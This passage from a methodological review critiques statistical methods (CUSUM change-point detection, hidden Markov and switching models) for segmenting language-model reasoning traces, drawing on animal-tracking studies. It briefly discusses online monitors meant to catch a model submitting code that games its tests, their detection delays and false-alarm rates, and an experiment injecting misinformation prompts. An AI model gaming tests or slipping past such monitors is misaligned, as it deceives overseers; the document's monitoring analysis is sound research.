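The individual traces are better evidence. Xu and colleagues print six, and describe each as a high plateau followed by a sharp fall and a low plateau. Six examples can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. They also classified the 7B model's traces by the sign of the log-likelihood ratio. The ratio became positive and stayed positive in 36 percent of traces, turned negative again at least once in 63 percent, and was never positive in 1 percent.

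Most traces went back and forth, but the classification is too strict for this to refute the two-phase account. In the worked example, where the change is perfectly abrupt, 12 percent of the steps after it have a negative ratio by chance. Over 20 such steps, the probability of at least one negative ratio is 92 percent, so nearly every trace would count as going back and forth. The 36 percent of traces that crossed the midpoint only once do not confirm the account either, because a smooth decline can do the same.

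Abrupt changes probably occur in some traces, but the fraction of traces that have them is unknown. One way to estimate it is to fit each trace with a single jump, a steady slope and a random drift, then count how often each model fits best. A quicker check is to simulate drifting traces with the same correlation between steps, align them in the same way as the real ones, and see whether the jump in the real traces is any larger than in the simulated ones.

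The same difficulty affects the two distributions that CUSUM needs. Xu and colleagues estimated f₀ and f₁ from the entropies in the uncertainty and confidence regions of 100 traces, then took the clear difference between them as confirmation that the regions are statistically distinguishable. But splitting any series into a high part and a low part will give two different distributions, even if the series declined gradually.

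### When successive steps are correlated

The eʰ guarantee assumes that each observation brings new evidence, but answer entropies don't fit this assumption well. Two successive interruptions of a trace that is already 10,000 tokens long differ by only 128 tokens, so if the model is overconfident at one step, it will probably be overconfident at the next.

In an extreme case, every entropy value appears twice in a row. The second copy adds no new information, but CUSUM counts it in full. A threshold of 6.9 then works like a threshold of 3.45 on the values without duplicates, and the guaranteed average time to a false alarm falls from about 1,000 steps to about 63.

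Partial correlation has the same effect. If successive entropies follow a first-order autoregressive process with correlation r, the variance of a long sum is (1 + r)/(1 − r) times what it would be under independence. For normally distributed entropies, the time to a false alarm then grows roughly as e to the power h(1 − r)/(1 + r) instead of eʰ. With r = 0.5, the exponent is a third as large, so for h = 6.9 the growth factor is about 10 instead of 1,000. One remedy is to compare each value with what the previous one predicts. In the example with r = 0.5, each step after the first in the new phase would then add only 0.9 to the sum, compared with 2.7 under the ordinary rule.

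Xu and colleagues acknowledge the dependence but say that CUSUM remains consistent, meaning that the estimated location of a change approaches the true one as the data accumulate. They cite a theorem by Kokoszka and Leipus (1998) that covers detectors of this type as long as the variance of a sum of n observations grows more slowly than n². The theorem supports using CUSUM to locate a change, but it doesn't give a false alarm rate. An autoregressive series with r = 0.5 easily satisfies the condition, because the variance of its sums grows in proportion to n, yet it loses most of the eʰ protection against false alarms.

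They also argue that their data meet the condition because the fall in entropy is large compared with the fluctuations around it, but the condition concerns how fast the variance grows, not the size of the fall. For a random drift like the one in the alignment example, the variance of a sum grows roughly as n³, so the condition fails in the case one would want to rule out.

Xu and colleagues' choice of thresholds suggests that the guarantee matters little in practice. By the formula, h = 9.2 would be enough for an average of 10,000 steps between false alarms. After trying values on 100 problems, they chose 35 for the 7B model, 65 for Qwen3 14B and 125 for Qwen3 4B. If the formula held, 125 would mean an average of about 10⁵⁴ steps between false alarms. They explain the large values as a safety margin, because accuracy keeps improving for about 20 steps after entropy falls. That is plausible,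 but correlated evidence would also require higher thresholds, and the experiments don't separate the two reasons.

The high thresholds do seem to protect accuracy. Among the traces that went back and forth, stopping early with CUSUM lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for Dynasor and 14.6 for DEER. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because the groups' combined accuracy without early stopping is about 62 percent, but accuracy for the same model and problems is 41 percent in the main results.

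### Detection afterwards and during generation

A high threshold delays the alarm. Dividing each threshold by the average evidence per step (0.87 to 1.31 for these models) gives expected delays of about 40 to 95 steps, or 5,000 to 12,000 tokens. For Qwen3 4B, the expected delay is 95 steps, but its average trace on the science questions is only 9,442 tokens, or about 74 steps. Many of those traces must have finished before CUSUM could raise an alarm, which helps explain why it saved only 4.9 percent of the tokens there.

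A researcher studying finished traces can avoid most of this delay, because data from both sides of a possible break help to locate it and there is no harm in deciding late. The finding that models settle 30 to 56 percent of the way through a trace relies on finished traces, since the percentage can't be calculated until the trace has ended. A monitor that runs during the trace can't locate the change as precisely. If it has to stop a model from submitting code that games its tests, an alarm 5,000 tokens after the change may come after the code is finished.

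The two uses therefore need different tests. For finished traces, the main measures are the distance between each estimated change point and the real one, and the numbers of missed and false changes. For a monitor, the main measure is the delay in detecting a change at a fixed rate of false alarms. Because steps are correlated, researchers should measure that rate on real traces in which nothing changed, at their intended threshold, rather than calculate it from eʰ.

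## Fitting a model of recurring modes and choosing how many

Change points divide a track into segments, but they don't show whether the fifth segment is the same kind of movement as the second. A hidden Markov model does, because it assumes the track keeps returning to a small set of states. The researcher has to specify what movement looks like within a state and how many states there are, and most of the difficulty comes from those two choices.

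### The hidden Markov model in full

A model with N states has an initial probability δᵢ for each state i and an N × N transition matrix. The entry γᵢⱼ is the probability of going from state i to state j in one step. Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal entry γᵢᵢ is the probability of staying in state i.

Michelot and Storey describe the usual choice for what each state produces. Step length l follows a gamma distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which has the density

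f(l) = lᵃ⁻¹ e^(−l/s) / (Γ(a) sᵃ), with a = μ²/σ² and s = σ²/μ.

Here Γ(a) is (a − 1)! when a is a whole number. The turning angle φ follows a von Mises distribution, a bell curve wrapped around a circle:

g(φ) = e^(κ cos(φ − λ)) / (2π I₀(κ)).

The mean turn is λ, and I₀(κ) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A large κ means turns cluster tightly around the mean, while κ = 0 makes all directions equally likely. Each state has its own μ, σ, λ and κ. Within a state, the model treats step length and turning angle as independent, so the density pⱼ(y) of an observation y in state j is the product of their densities.

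Nobody observes the states, so the probability of a track has to be added up over every possible sequence of them. With four states and 100 steps there are about 10⁶⁰ sequences. The forward recursion gets the same total with about 1,600 multiplications by carrying one running number per state:

α₁(j) = δⱼ pⱼ(y₁), αₜ(j) = pⱼ(yₜ) × Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) γᵢⱼ.

The sum of the α values at the last step is the likelihood, the probability density of the whole track under the model. Fitting means finding the parameters that maximise it. A common method is expectation–maximisation, which computes how probable each state is at each step, re-estimates each state's parameters from the steps weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable sequence of states. It uses the same recursion as α but replaces the sum with its largest term and records which term that was.

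#### Two states and three observations

Suppose that in a "travel" state, steps have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and turns cluster around zero with κ = 2. In a "search" state, steps have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and all turns are equally likely. The animal starts in each state with probability 0.5 and stays in its current state with probability 0.9. It takes a step of 4 with no turn, a step of 1 with a turn of 90 degrees, and a step of 3 with no turn.

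For the first observation, the travel state has a step density of 4³e⁻⁴/6 = 0.195 and a turn density of 0.516, which multiply to 0.101. The other densities follow in the same way.

| Step, turn | Density in travel | Density in search | α, travel | α, search | Chance of search, so far | Chance of search, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0° | 0.101 | 0.0029 | 0.0504 | 0.00146 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
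| 1, 90° | 0.00428 | 0.0586 | 0.000195 | 0.000372 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 3, 0° | 0.116 | 0.0079 | 0.0000246 | 0.0000028 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the second row, α for travel is (0.0504 × 0.9 + 0.00146 × 0.1) × 0.00428. On its own, the second step is almost 14 times as likely under search as under travel. Viterbi decoding still labels all three steps as travel, because switching to search and back has probability 0.1 × 0.1, whereas staying in travel has probability 0.9 × 0.9. Overall, the all-travel sequence is six times as probable as the sequence travel, search, travel.

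The smoothing that makes the method robust to odd steps can therefore also erase a real event that lasts one step, such as a one-sentence change of plan. The estimate also changes as later steps arrive. With only the first two steps, a monitor would have put the chance of search at 66 percent, and the third step lowers it to 25 percent.

### Replacing the turning angle

The von Mises distribution describes directions on a circle. Its extension to more dimensions, the von Mises–Fisher distribution, gives each direction a density proportional to e^(κ cos θ), where θ is the angle from the previous step. In 3,584 dimensions, this makes the cosine almost constant within a state, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Two states with average cosines of −0.1 and −0.2 would then be about six standard deviations apart, and a typical step from one state would be tens of millions of times more likely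 under that state than under the other. Real activation vectors don't spread evenly over their dimensions, so their cosines probably vary much more, and the model would treat ordinary variation as near-certain switches between states. Fitting a normal distribution to the cosines would avoid this, but it would still leave out almost all information about the direction of movement.

A switching dynamical system predicts the whole next position instead. Each state i has its own linear rule,

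zₜ₊₁ = Aᵢ zₜ + bᵢ + noise,

where z is the position, Aᵢ is a matrix, bᵢ is a fixed displacement, and the noise has its own covariance in each state. In one dimension, A = 1 and b = 2 describes a track that advances by two at every step. With A = 0.5 and b = 0, the track halves its distance from zero each time. The forward recursion, expectation–maximisation and decoding work as before, with the density of the next position taking the place of f and g.

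The states now depend on location as well as movement. If A is zero for a state, the track's next position is b wherever it was before, so that state describes only a location. A fitted switching system can therefore divide a trace by topic or by position in the answer, rather than by how the track moves.

For vectors of 3,584 entries, each matrix A has 12.8 million numbers, so researchers first reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions. With 40 dimensions, each state has 1,600 numbers in A, 40 in b and 820 in the covariance.

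### Four states from short traces

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted a switching system to about 9,800 traces from eight models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B. They recorded the last layer's activation vector at the end of each sentence, dropped the smallest steps, and kept 40 principal components, which accounted for about half the variance.

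A single linear rule for predicting the next position explained 51 percent of the variance (R² = 0.51). Its errors formed several clumps. Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to them, and two standard criteria (AIC and BIC, explained below) suggested four components. The switching system with four states then reached an R² of 0.68 on traces it had not seen.

Part of that gain comes from other differences between the models. In a separate comparison, a one-state model in the same 40 dimensions scored 0.58, and the four-state model scored 0.74. Carson and Reisizadeh don't explain why it is 0.74 there and 0.68 elsewhere. A model with four states that differed only in b, and with no dependence on the current position, scored 0.35. So a smooth pull that depends on position seems to matter more than switching between states.

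The prediction may also have used information from later positions. The formula uses state probabilities based on positions up to the present, but the paper reports computing them by forward–backward inference, which ordinarily uses later positions too. That would greatly inflate the variance explained. For example, if one splits pure Gaussian noise at zero and knows in advance which side each value falls on, predicting each value with its side's average "explains" 64 percent of the variance.

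The corpus has about 40,000 transitions, or roughly four per trace. Traces this short can hardly contain modes that last and recur, and one that included exploring, calculating and checking would have to change mode at almost every sentence. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the states are phases such as decomposing a problem, synthesising an answer or looping in failure, but the fit doesn't show that these descriptions are correct.

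Their second experiment used about 3,000 longer traces, of some 50 sentences each, from Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B. In some traces they inserted prompts designed to push the model towards misinformation, and at each step they asked the model whether the false claim was true. A three-state system predicted whether the model would end up accepting the claim. Its accuracy was 0.88 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for a small recurrent neural network. This is a more convincing case of a lasting shift, since the models' answers were mostly near "true" or "false". But the experimenters caused the shift with the inserted prompts, and they did not compare the system with a classifier that read the text.

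### Base models and reasoning models

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, asked whether training a model to reason changes how it moves between states. They compared four base models with their reasoning versions. Three of the reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 distillations (of Llama 8B, Qwen 14B and Qwen Math 1.5B), and the fourth was QwQ-32B, which they paired with Qwen2.5-32B. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500, SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) and MMLU-Pro.

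They took the activation vector at the last token of each sentence and reduced it with CEBRA, a method from neuroscience. CEBRA trains a neural network, the encoder, to place related points close together and unrelated ones far apart. For a sentence with embedding z, the training minimises

−log [ e^(z·z⁺/τ) / (e^(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ e^(z·z⁻/τ)) ],

where z⁺ is the embedding of a neighbouring sentence, each z⁻ belongs to a distant sentence or another problem, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. They then fitted switching systems with different numbers of states and let BIC choose among them. The table gives averages over the four sets of problems, with the base model first.

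| Model pair | Number of states | Chance of staying | Distance from uniform switching | Chance of staying minus 1/states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 32B / QwQ | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

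Despite the paper's title, persistence rose clearly only in the Llama pair, where the average visit to a state lengthened from about 3.3 sentences to 5.6. It hardly changed in the two smaller Qwen pairs. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on the distance from uniform switching, which rose in all four pairs. They interpret that rise as a more differentiated pattern of transitions.

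However, the distance adds almost no information beyond the first two columns of numbers. It measures how far each row of the transition matrix is from uniform, with probability 1/K for each of the K states. If the probability of staying in the same state is the only one in a row above 1/K, the distance equals that probability minus 1/K, however the other transitions are arranged. The last column shows this difference, which matches the reported distances to within 0.02. The rise for Qwen 14B therefore reflects the larger number of states and is not evidence that the states follow a characteristic order.

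The chance of staying in the same state also can't be safely compared between models with different numbers of states, as Harrasse and colleagues themselves prove. Suppose a real mode continues with probability 0.9, and the fitted model represents it as two identical copies, with each step of the mode equally likely to fall in either. The chance of staying in the same copy is only 0.45, yet the model fits the data exactly as well as one with a single copy.

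Their comparison with the number of states fixed at five is better. On GSM8K problems that both versions of Qwen 14B solved, the chance of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next rose from 0.71 to 0.90, and the average run in one state grew from 2.9 sentences to 8.7. For Qwen 1.5B, the chance of staying rose from 0.56 to 0.69. So the versions do seem to differ, even when both answer correctly.

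The Llama gap could still come from a difference in sentence length, because the chance of staying in a mode depends on the sampling interval, which here is one sentence. If every mode lasts 60 words, a model that writes 20-word sentences stays in its mode with probability 0.67 per sentence, and one that writes 10-word sentences stays with probability 0.83. This difference is about the size of the Llama gap, and Harrasse and colleagues don't report correcting for sentence length.

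The choice of layer raises another doubt. The stated reason for preferring middle layers is that the next output dominates the final layer, but the averages in the main table match the last-layer results for the three smaller pairs.

#### What their controls rule out

Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the order of the sentence vectors before fitting. On GSM8K, the average run for the reasoning version of Qwen 14B fell from 8.0 sentences to 3.0, and the switching system went from predicting slightly better than a single linear rule to predicting much worse than one. Like other shuffling tests, this shows only that neighbouring positions are related.

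CEBRA could itself have created the persistence, because it learns to place neighbouring sentences close together. To test this, the researchers retrained it on pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same trace. In all 12 combinations of model and problem set, the reasoning model was still more likely than the base model to stay in its current state. For Llama on GSM8K, the probability of staying fell from 0.64 to 0.58 for the base model and from 0.77 to 0.74 for the reasoning model. The new pairing removes one source of persistence but may strengthen another. If any two sentences from a trace count as related, a perfect encoder would put the whole trace in one place, and the trace would never change state. The researchers also tried principal components, which involve no pairing. The gap between base and reasoning models remained, but persistence was markedly lower for both.

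The state-swap test kept the fitted linear rules but randomly changed which state used which rule. Predictions became much worse, so the rules do differ. But they can differ even without separate modes. Suppose a track between −1 and 1 always moves from x to x². Two straight lines approximate this curve quite well, one sloping down on the left and one sloping up on the right. Swapping the lines makes the predictions much worse, even though the track follows one rule throughout.

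Using recurring modes instead of a single linear rule raises R² by only 0.04 to 0.12 on GSM8K and MATH-500. In all six comparisons on those two sets, the gain is larger for the base model than for the reasoning model, which fits poorly with the claim that reasoning models have the richer system of states.

Harrasse and colleagues also pushed a base model's activation vector, every 20 tokens, towards the transition to which the reasoning model's switching system assigned the highest probability. They used problems on which the base model had failed eight times out of eight, and with the push it solved 22 to 60 percent of them within eight tries. However, the baseline of zero comes from the same attempts used to select the problems. A model with a 10 percent chance per attempt fails eight times in a row 43 percent of the time, and would then solve the problem within eight new attempts 57 percent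 of the time without any push. A new set of attempts without the push would show how much it contributed.

### Why information criteria ask for too many states

More states always fit at least as well, so researchers use criteria that penalise the number of parameters p:

AIC = −2 log L + 2p, BIC = −2 log L + p log T,

where L is the likelihood and T the number of observations. The model with the lowest score wins. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, show that this goes wrong when the description of each state is too simple. They simulated tracks with two real states and 5,000 observations, and each time added one complication that the fitted model ignored, such as a few outliers, a daily rhythm or differences between animals. In all seven of these scenarios, both criteria mostly chose more than two states.

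The extra states fit patterns in the data that the model would otherwise miss. For example, if step lengths in one state have a heavier tail than a gamma distribution allows, a mixture of two gamma distributions fits them better. A two-state model with such a mixture is mathematically identical to a certain three-state model, so the criterion selects three states, even though the third is only the tail of the second.

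BIC is more likely to accept a spurious state when the data set is large. Suppose the state adds ten parameters and improves the log-likelihood by 0.01 per observation. BIC doubles the total improvement, so with 1,000 observations the gain is 20. The penalty is 69, so BIC rejects the state. With 5,000 observations, the gain is 100 and the penalty is 85, so BIC accepts it.

For example, ecologists fitted models to the movements of Florida panthers, using 10,000 or more hourly positions per animal. According to BIC, models that ignored the time of day needed six or more states. When the ecologists let the chance of switching states follow a daily cycle, four or five were enough, but that was still more than they could interpret.

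Position in a reasoning trace is somewhat like time of day, since traces tend to set up the problem early and state the answer late. Neither study of language models let the switching probabilities depend on this position. Carson and Reisizadeh tried fitting a single Gaussian and a single Laplace distribution to the sizes of the prediction errors, and both fitted badly. This rules out those two shapes, but four Gaussians can imitate many other single distributions, including one whose smallest steps have been filtered out.

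Harrasse and colleagues found that predictions improved up to a small number of states and then levelled off. They did not try a more flexible rule within one state. They found more states in reasoning models, but this may be partly because those models tend to write more sentences per problem, and BIC selects more states when there are more observations.

### Local optima

Expectation–maximisation never lowers the likelihood, but it stops at the first peak it reaches, and a different starting point can lead to a higher one. For example, a two-state model of an animal that rests, feeds and travels might separate rest from the other two behaviours when fitted from one starting point, and travel from the other two when fitted from another. The usual remedy is to fit the model from many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

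Carson and Reisizadeh started their three-state model from one clustering of the data and don't describe any other starts. Harrasse and colleagues ran several random seeds but averaged the results instead of keeping the best fit. Their numbers suggest that the fit depends on the starting point. For the reasoning version of Qwen 14B on GSM8K, the chosen number of states averaged 6.6, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between runs on the same problems.

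### Correlation within a state

Correlation between steps in the same state also makes AIC and BIC favor extra states, as Pohle and colleagues found when they simulated states whose average step length drifted slowly. Both language model studies handle this problem better than the others. The switching system accounts for much of the correlation because it makes each position depend on the one before.

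However, it accounts for only the previous sentence. If a position also depends on the sentence before that, the errors will be correlated, and extra states can absorb that correlation. Carson and Reisizadeh report that tracks simulated from their model had realistic autocorrelations, which is a useful check, but they give no figures. Harrasse and colleagues don't report whether their errors were correlated.

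### Geometric dwell times

If the chance of staying in a state is a constant q, a visit lasts exactly k steps with probability (1 − q)qᵏ⁻¹. This is a geometric distribution, so the most likely length is always one step. With q = 0.82, 18 percent of visits last a single sentence. That seems wrong for an activity such as checking an answer, which usually takes several. When Pohle and colleagues simulated a state whose visits lasted four steps on average and rarely only one, the criteria again selected extra states.

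Carson and Reisizadeh did not examine dwell times. Harrasse and colleagues tested a closely related assumption, that the next state depends only on the current one. Under that assumption, the two-step transition matrix should equal the square of the one-step matrix. Sequences from reasoning models came closer to this than shuffled sequences did, and one-step memory had a better BIC than two-step memory in most runs. But Harrasse and colleagues ran these tests on decoded sequences, and the decoding already assumes one-step memory. Plotting a histogram of dwell times against the geometric curve would have been simple and more informative.

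### Pooling unlike tracks

In another simulation, Pohle and colleagues combined ten animals that shared two modes but differed in how far they moved when active. The criteria selected models with extra states that separated fast animals from slow ones. In work on language models, the individuals can be different models, problems or topics.

This risk is greater for Carson and Reisizadeh. They describe one corpus of traces from eight models and four states for that corpus, so some of the states could separate one model from another. Their transfer tests confirm that the models differ. A system fitted to Llama-2-70B on school maths had an R² of 0.73 on the same model and task, 0.65 on the same model with another task, and 0.48 on Mistral-7B with the same task. It's also unclear how they applied one model's rules to another, since Llama-2-70B has activation vectors of 8,192 entries and Mistral-7B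 has 4,096. Harrasse and colleagues avoid mixing models by fitting each model and problem set separately, but they still pool thousands of problems within a set.

Giving each individual its own parameters can make states hard to compare across individuals. Glennie, Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Markov models*, fitted three states to the movements of garter snakes and let each snake's average step in each state vary around a common value. The states were distinct for the population, but for some snakes the first two overlapped heavily, so "state 2" no longer clearly meant the same thing for every snake. The same could happen if a researcher gave each problem its own parameters for a "checking" mode.

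### Traps in more elaborate models

Some of the natural next steps for language models have known problems as well. Glennie and colleagues discuss three that matter here:

- Continuous-time models allow irregular gaps between observations, which would suit sentences of unequal length. They assume that an observation depends only on the state at that moment, but the distance moved over a gap depends on everything that happened during it. In simulations based on Antarctic petrels, errors grew with the gap, and Glennie and colleagues suggest keeping it shorter than the shortest average visit to a state.
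- Hierarchical models have slow states that each contain their own set of fast ones, for example a sentence-level plan above token-level activity. They assume that the slow state changes only at fixed boundaries. When Glennie and colleagues shifted the real changes away from those boundaries, some estimates became badly biased. A model that changes its plan halfway through a sentence would break this assumption.
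- Two-stage analyses decode the states first and then treat them as data. In the three-step example, decoding labels the middle step "travel" and discards the 25 percent chance that it was search.

Neither language model study used the first two kinds of model. Harrasse and colleagues used the third approach, assigning each sentence its most probable state and then computing persistence from those labels. They don't report how uncertain the labels were.

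### The order of checks

Starting values should be checked first, because every later result depends on having found the best fit. An analyst can fit each candidate number of states from, say, 50 random starts and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. If only one start reaches that likelihood, 50 starts were too few. If several quite different solutions have nearly the same likelihood, the data don't determine the states.

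The next step is to simulate tracks from the fitted model and compare them with real ones on features that the fitting didn't target directly, such as dwell times, directness over 20 sentences and correlations between distant sentences. For the panthers, models without a daily cycle reproduced the correlation between neighbouring hours but missed the one at 24 hours. It is just as important to fit a one-state null model to the same traces, simulate from it and run the whole procedure on the simulated traces. If BIC also selects four states for those, finding four in the real traces is not evidence of distinct modes.

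Residuals then show where the model fails. For each coordinate of each new position, the residual is the model's probability, calculated before the position is observed, of a value at or below the observed one. If the model is right, these probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent from one sentence to the next. If they vary with sentence length or with where the sentence falls in the trace, adding that variable to the model is better than adding another state.

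The last check is whether fitting the model to different data produces the same states. The analyst splits the traces into two halves that share no problems, fits a model to each half, and uses both models to label a third set of traces. Once the analyst has matched the states between the two models, the two sets of labels should agree far more often than they would by chance.

Harrasse and colleagues tried something similar across problem sets, using one encoder trained on GSM8K. They report a similarity of at least 0.85 between the transition matrices for GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro. But by their formula, two four-state matrices with staying probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, and the rest spread evenly over the other states, have a similarity of 0.92 whatever the states represent. More persuasively, rules fitted to one of these sets also predicted the other two better than a linear baseline did.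 Counting how often two separately fitted models give the same sentence the same label would test whether the states themselves match.

If models with three and four states both pass, Pohle and colleagues advise reporting both.

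## Checking fitted states against independent evidence

A state that appears in two separately fitted models is a reproducible pattern of movement, but the researcher gives it a name such as "foraging". Ecologists have tested how often such names are wrong by attaching a second instrument to the animal, such as a camera, a microphone or a depth recorder.

### Cameras on caribou

Larue and colleagues studied 81 female caribou from two herds, one in Alaska and the Yukon and one in Quebec. Their collars recorded positions and filmed 9 or 10 seconds of video every 20 minutes in daylight. People classified about 69,000 of the clips by behavior. The researchers then fitted models with two states (stationary and travelling) and three (with foraging added), and compared the state assigned to each step with the clip filmed at its start.

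The best match was 73.6 percent, with two states and a fix every 20 minutes. With three states and a fix every two hours, the match fell to 41.8 percent in one herd and 40.5 percent in the other. Picking one of three labels at random would match 33 percent of the time.

Some state labels matched the observed behaviour much better than others. In the Alaskan herd's three-state model at 20 minutes, more than half of "stationary" steps began with the caribou chewing the cud, 7.7 percent with it eating and only 0.5 percent with it travelling. At 60 minutes, 40.2 percent of "stationary" steps began with it eating. Eating matched worst overall, probably because caribou eat both while standing and while walking, so eating has no typical step length. The "foraging" state also contained every other behaviour.

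Part of the mismatch arises because a fitted state describes a whole step, while a nine-second clip covers less than one percent of a 20-minute step. A caribou can rest, walk and eat within a single two-hour step. Larue and colleagues therefore call the study a partial validation, and deliberately kept the models simple to show what can go wrong.

The score also depended on how they sorted overlapping behaviours. In the Quebec herd, a caribou that ate while walking counted as travelling in the two-state comparison and as foraging in the three-state one. A researcher needs a similar rule for sentences of reasoning that contain both a calculation and a check, and should choose it before seeing the fitted states.

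### Feeding calls and dives

A fishing bat makes a rapid burst of calls (a feeding buzz) as it closes in on prey. *Acoustic evaluation of behavioral states predicted from GPS tracking* used these buzzes to test five segmentation methods on 15 trips by 11 bats. Each bat's tag recorded a position every 15 seconds and half a second of sound every 5 seconds. A two-state hidden Markov model separated slow flight with turns in all directions (averaging 47 metres per step) from faster, nearly straight flight (84 metres).

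There were 688 buzzes and 12,038 positions, so a method that labelled every position "commuting" would be right about 94 percent of the time. The study therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of buzzes labelled foraging and the share of buzz-free positions labelled commuting. Guessing scores 50 percent. The hidden Markov model had the highest median, 67.3 percent, while the other methods scored between 61.5 and 64.1 percent. Its lead over first-passage time and change point analysis was not statistically significant.

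The buzzes are an imperfect standard. A bat searching between two attacks makes no buzz, so a correct "foraging" label there counts as an error. The recordings also had gaps, and when the researchers thinned continuous recordings from three other bats in the same way, the thinned recordings captured only 77 percent of foraging bouts. But all five methods also made real errors, missing the buzzes that came during straight outward flight with no obvious change in speed or direction.

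Balanced accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a method locates the point where one behaviour ends and the next begins. On one trip, the five methods found 13, 31, 80, 138 and 145 separate foraging segments, although their median scores differ by less than six points. This disagreement matters more than the scores to someone who wants to locate a change of strategy.

Bennison, Bearhop and colleagues (2017), in *Search and foraging behaviors from movement data*, compared seven methods on the tracks of 17 gannets from Great Saltee in Ireland and Bass Rock in Scotland. Depth recorders on the same birds registered 5,002 dives. Five of the methods label stretches of track as search, so their results are comparable. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Great Saltee and the second is for Bass Rock. The last column is the share of dives that fell within stretches labelled search,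 minus the share of positions labelled search, because a method that labelled 42 percent of positions at random would include about 42 percent of the dives.

| Method | Dives inside "search" | Positions labelled "search" | Gain over random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 81%, 81% | 42%, 37% | 39, 45 points |
| Fixed cut-offs for speed and winding | 77%, 58% | 37%, 29% | 40, 29 points |
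| Expectation-maximization binary clustering | 51%, 46% | 21%, 27% | 30, 19 points |
| First-passage time | 31%, 30% | 17%, 17% | 14, 13 points |
| k-means clustering | 38%, 22% | 27%, 19% | 10, 3 points |

The hidden Markov model does well, but partly because it labels more of the track as search. First-passage time could not have detected many dives, because the researchers counted only the longest sixth of passage times as search. The cut-offs had an unfair advantage, because ecologists had derived them partly from the dives of the Bass Rock birds.

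Between 46 and 80 percent of the stretches labelled "search" contained no dive. Those labels may still be correct, because a gannet can search for a long time and find nothing. The lack of a dive is therefore only weak evidence that the bird wasn't looking for food, although a dive is good evidence that it was.

Another method learned to predict dives directly from the movement data. It found only 22 percent of the held-out dives, and a version trained at one colony did hardly better than chance at the other. If a detector can fail to transfer between two colonies of the same species, there is little reason to assume that a detector tuned on one language model will work on another.

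### Lévy flights

Data from a second instrument can also overturn an explanation that fits the track well. A Lévy flight is a random walk with many short steps and a few very long ones, in which the probability of a step of length l falls as l to the power −μ, with μ between 1 and 3. In 1996, researchers reported that wandering albatrosses search for food in Lévy flights. Loggers on the birds' legs recorded when the leg was wet, and the researchers counted every dry spell as a flight, which gave them 363 flights.

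Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (2007), in *Revisiting Lévy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses, bumblebees and deer*, found that the longest albatross flights reported in earlier data had not happened. Satellite transmitters carried on six of the trips showed that the birds spent many of the dry hours on their nesting island. One dry spell of 46 hours contained only 5 hours of flight. After the correction, the longest flight fell from 99 hours to 20, and the durations no longer followed a power law. A newer set of 1,416 flights fitted a gamma distribution instead. Edwards and colleagues also criticised the practice of fitting a straight line to a logarithmic plot without testing other distributions.

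Benhamou, in *How many animals really do the Lévy walk?* (2007), made a broader objection that applies even to perfect data. An animal that alternates between intensive and extensive search, following an ordinary random walk in each, can produce a track that looks like a Lévy walk. Suppose 90 percent of steps come from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the rest from one with mean 10. Then 42 percent of steps are longer than 1, 12 percent are longer than 3, and 3.7 percent are longer than 10. A power law with μ = 2 that also has 42 percent of steps longer than 1 has 14 percent longer than 3 and 4.2 percent longer than 10. The two distributions differ clearly only for very long steps, such as those longer than 30, which make up 0.5 percent of the mixture and 1.4 percent of the power law. With a few hundred steps, one could easily mistake either process for the other.

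The Lévy-like pattern has other possible explanations. Petrovskii, Mashanova and Jansen, in *Variation in individual walking behaviour creates the impression of a Lévy flight*, traced it in aphids to pooling data from insects that moved different distances. *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains* notes that the spacing of trees can explain it in spider monkeys. The explanations can also overlap. Reynolds (2014), in *Mussels realize Weierstrassian Lévy walks as composite correlated random walks*, argues that mussels approximate a Lévy walk by switching between three modes.

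The same ambiguity arises when a language model's track has many short steps and a few very long ones. The model might be switching between modes, or following one rule that sometimes produces a long step. The pattern could also come from pooling easy and hard problems, or from the layout of the text. The order of the steps helps a little, since lasting modes should group long steps together, unlike independent draws. But a long table or a block of code could also group them, so the track alone will rarely show which explanation is right.

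### What could play the part of the collar

The most common source of labels is a judge model, a second language model that reads the reasoning trace and assigns a behaviour to each part. Raw agreement between a judge and another source is misleading when one label is rare. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge with an automatic check of tool logs on whether an agent's answers had support in what its tools returned. They agreed on 77.6 percent of 1,917 traces. But the check passed 20.9 percent of answers and the judge only 6.4 percent, so two unrelated verdicts with those rates would agree on 75.4 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

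kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here it is (0.776 − 0.754) / 0.246, or 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

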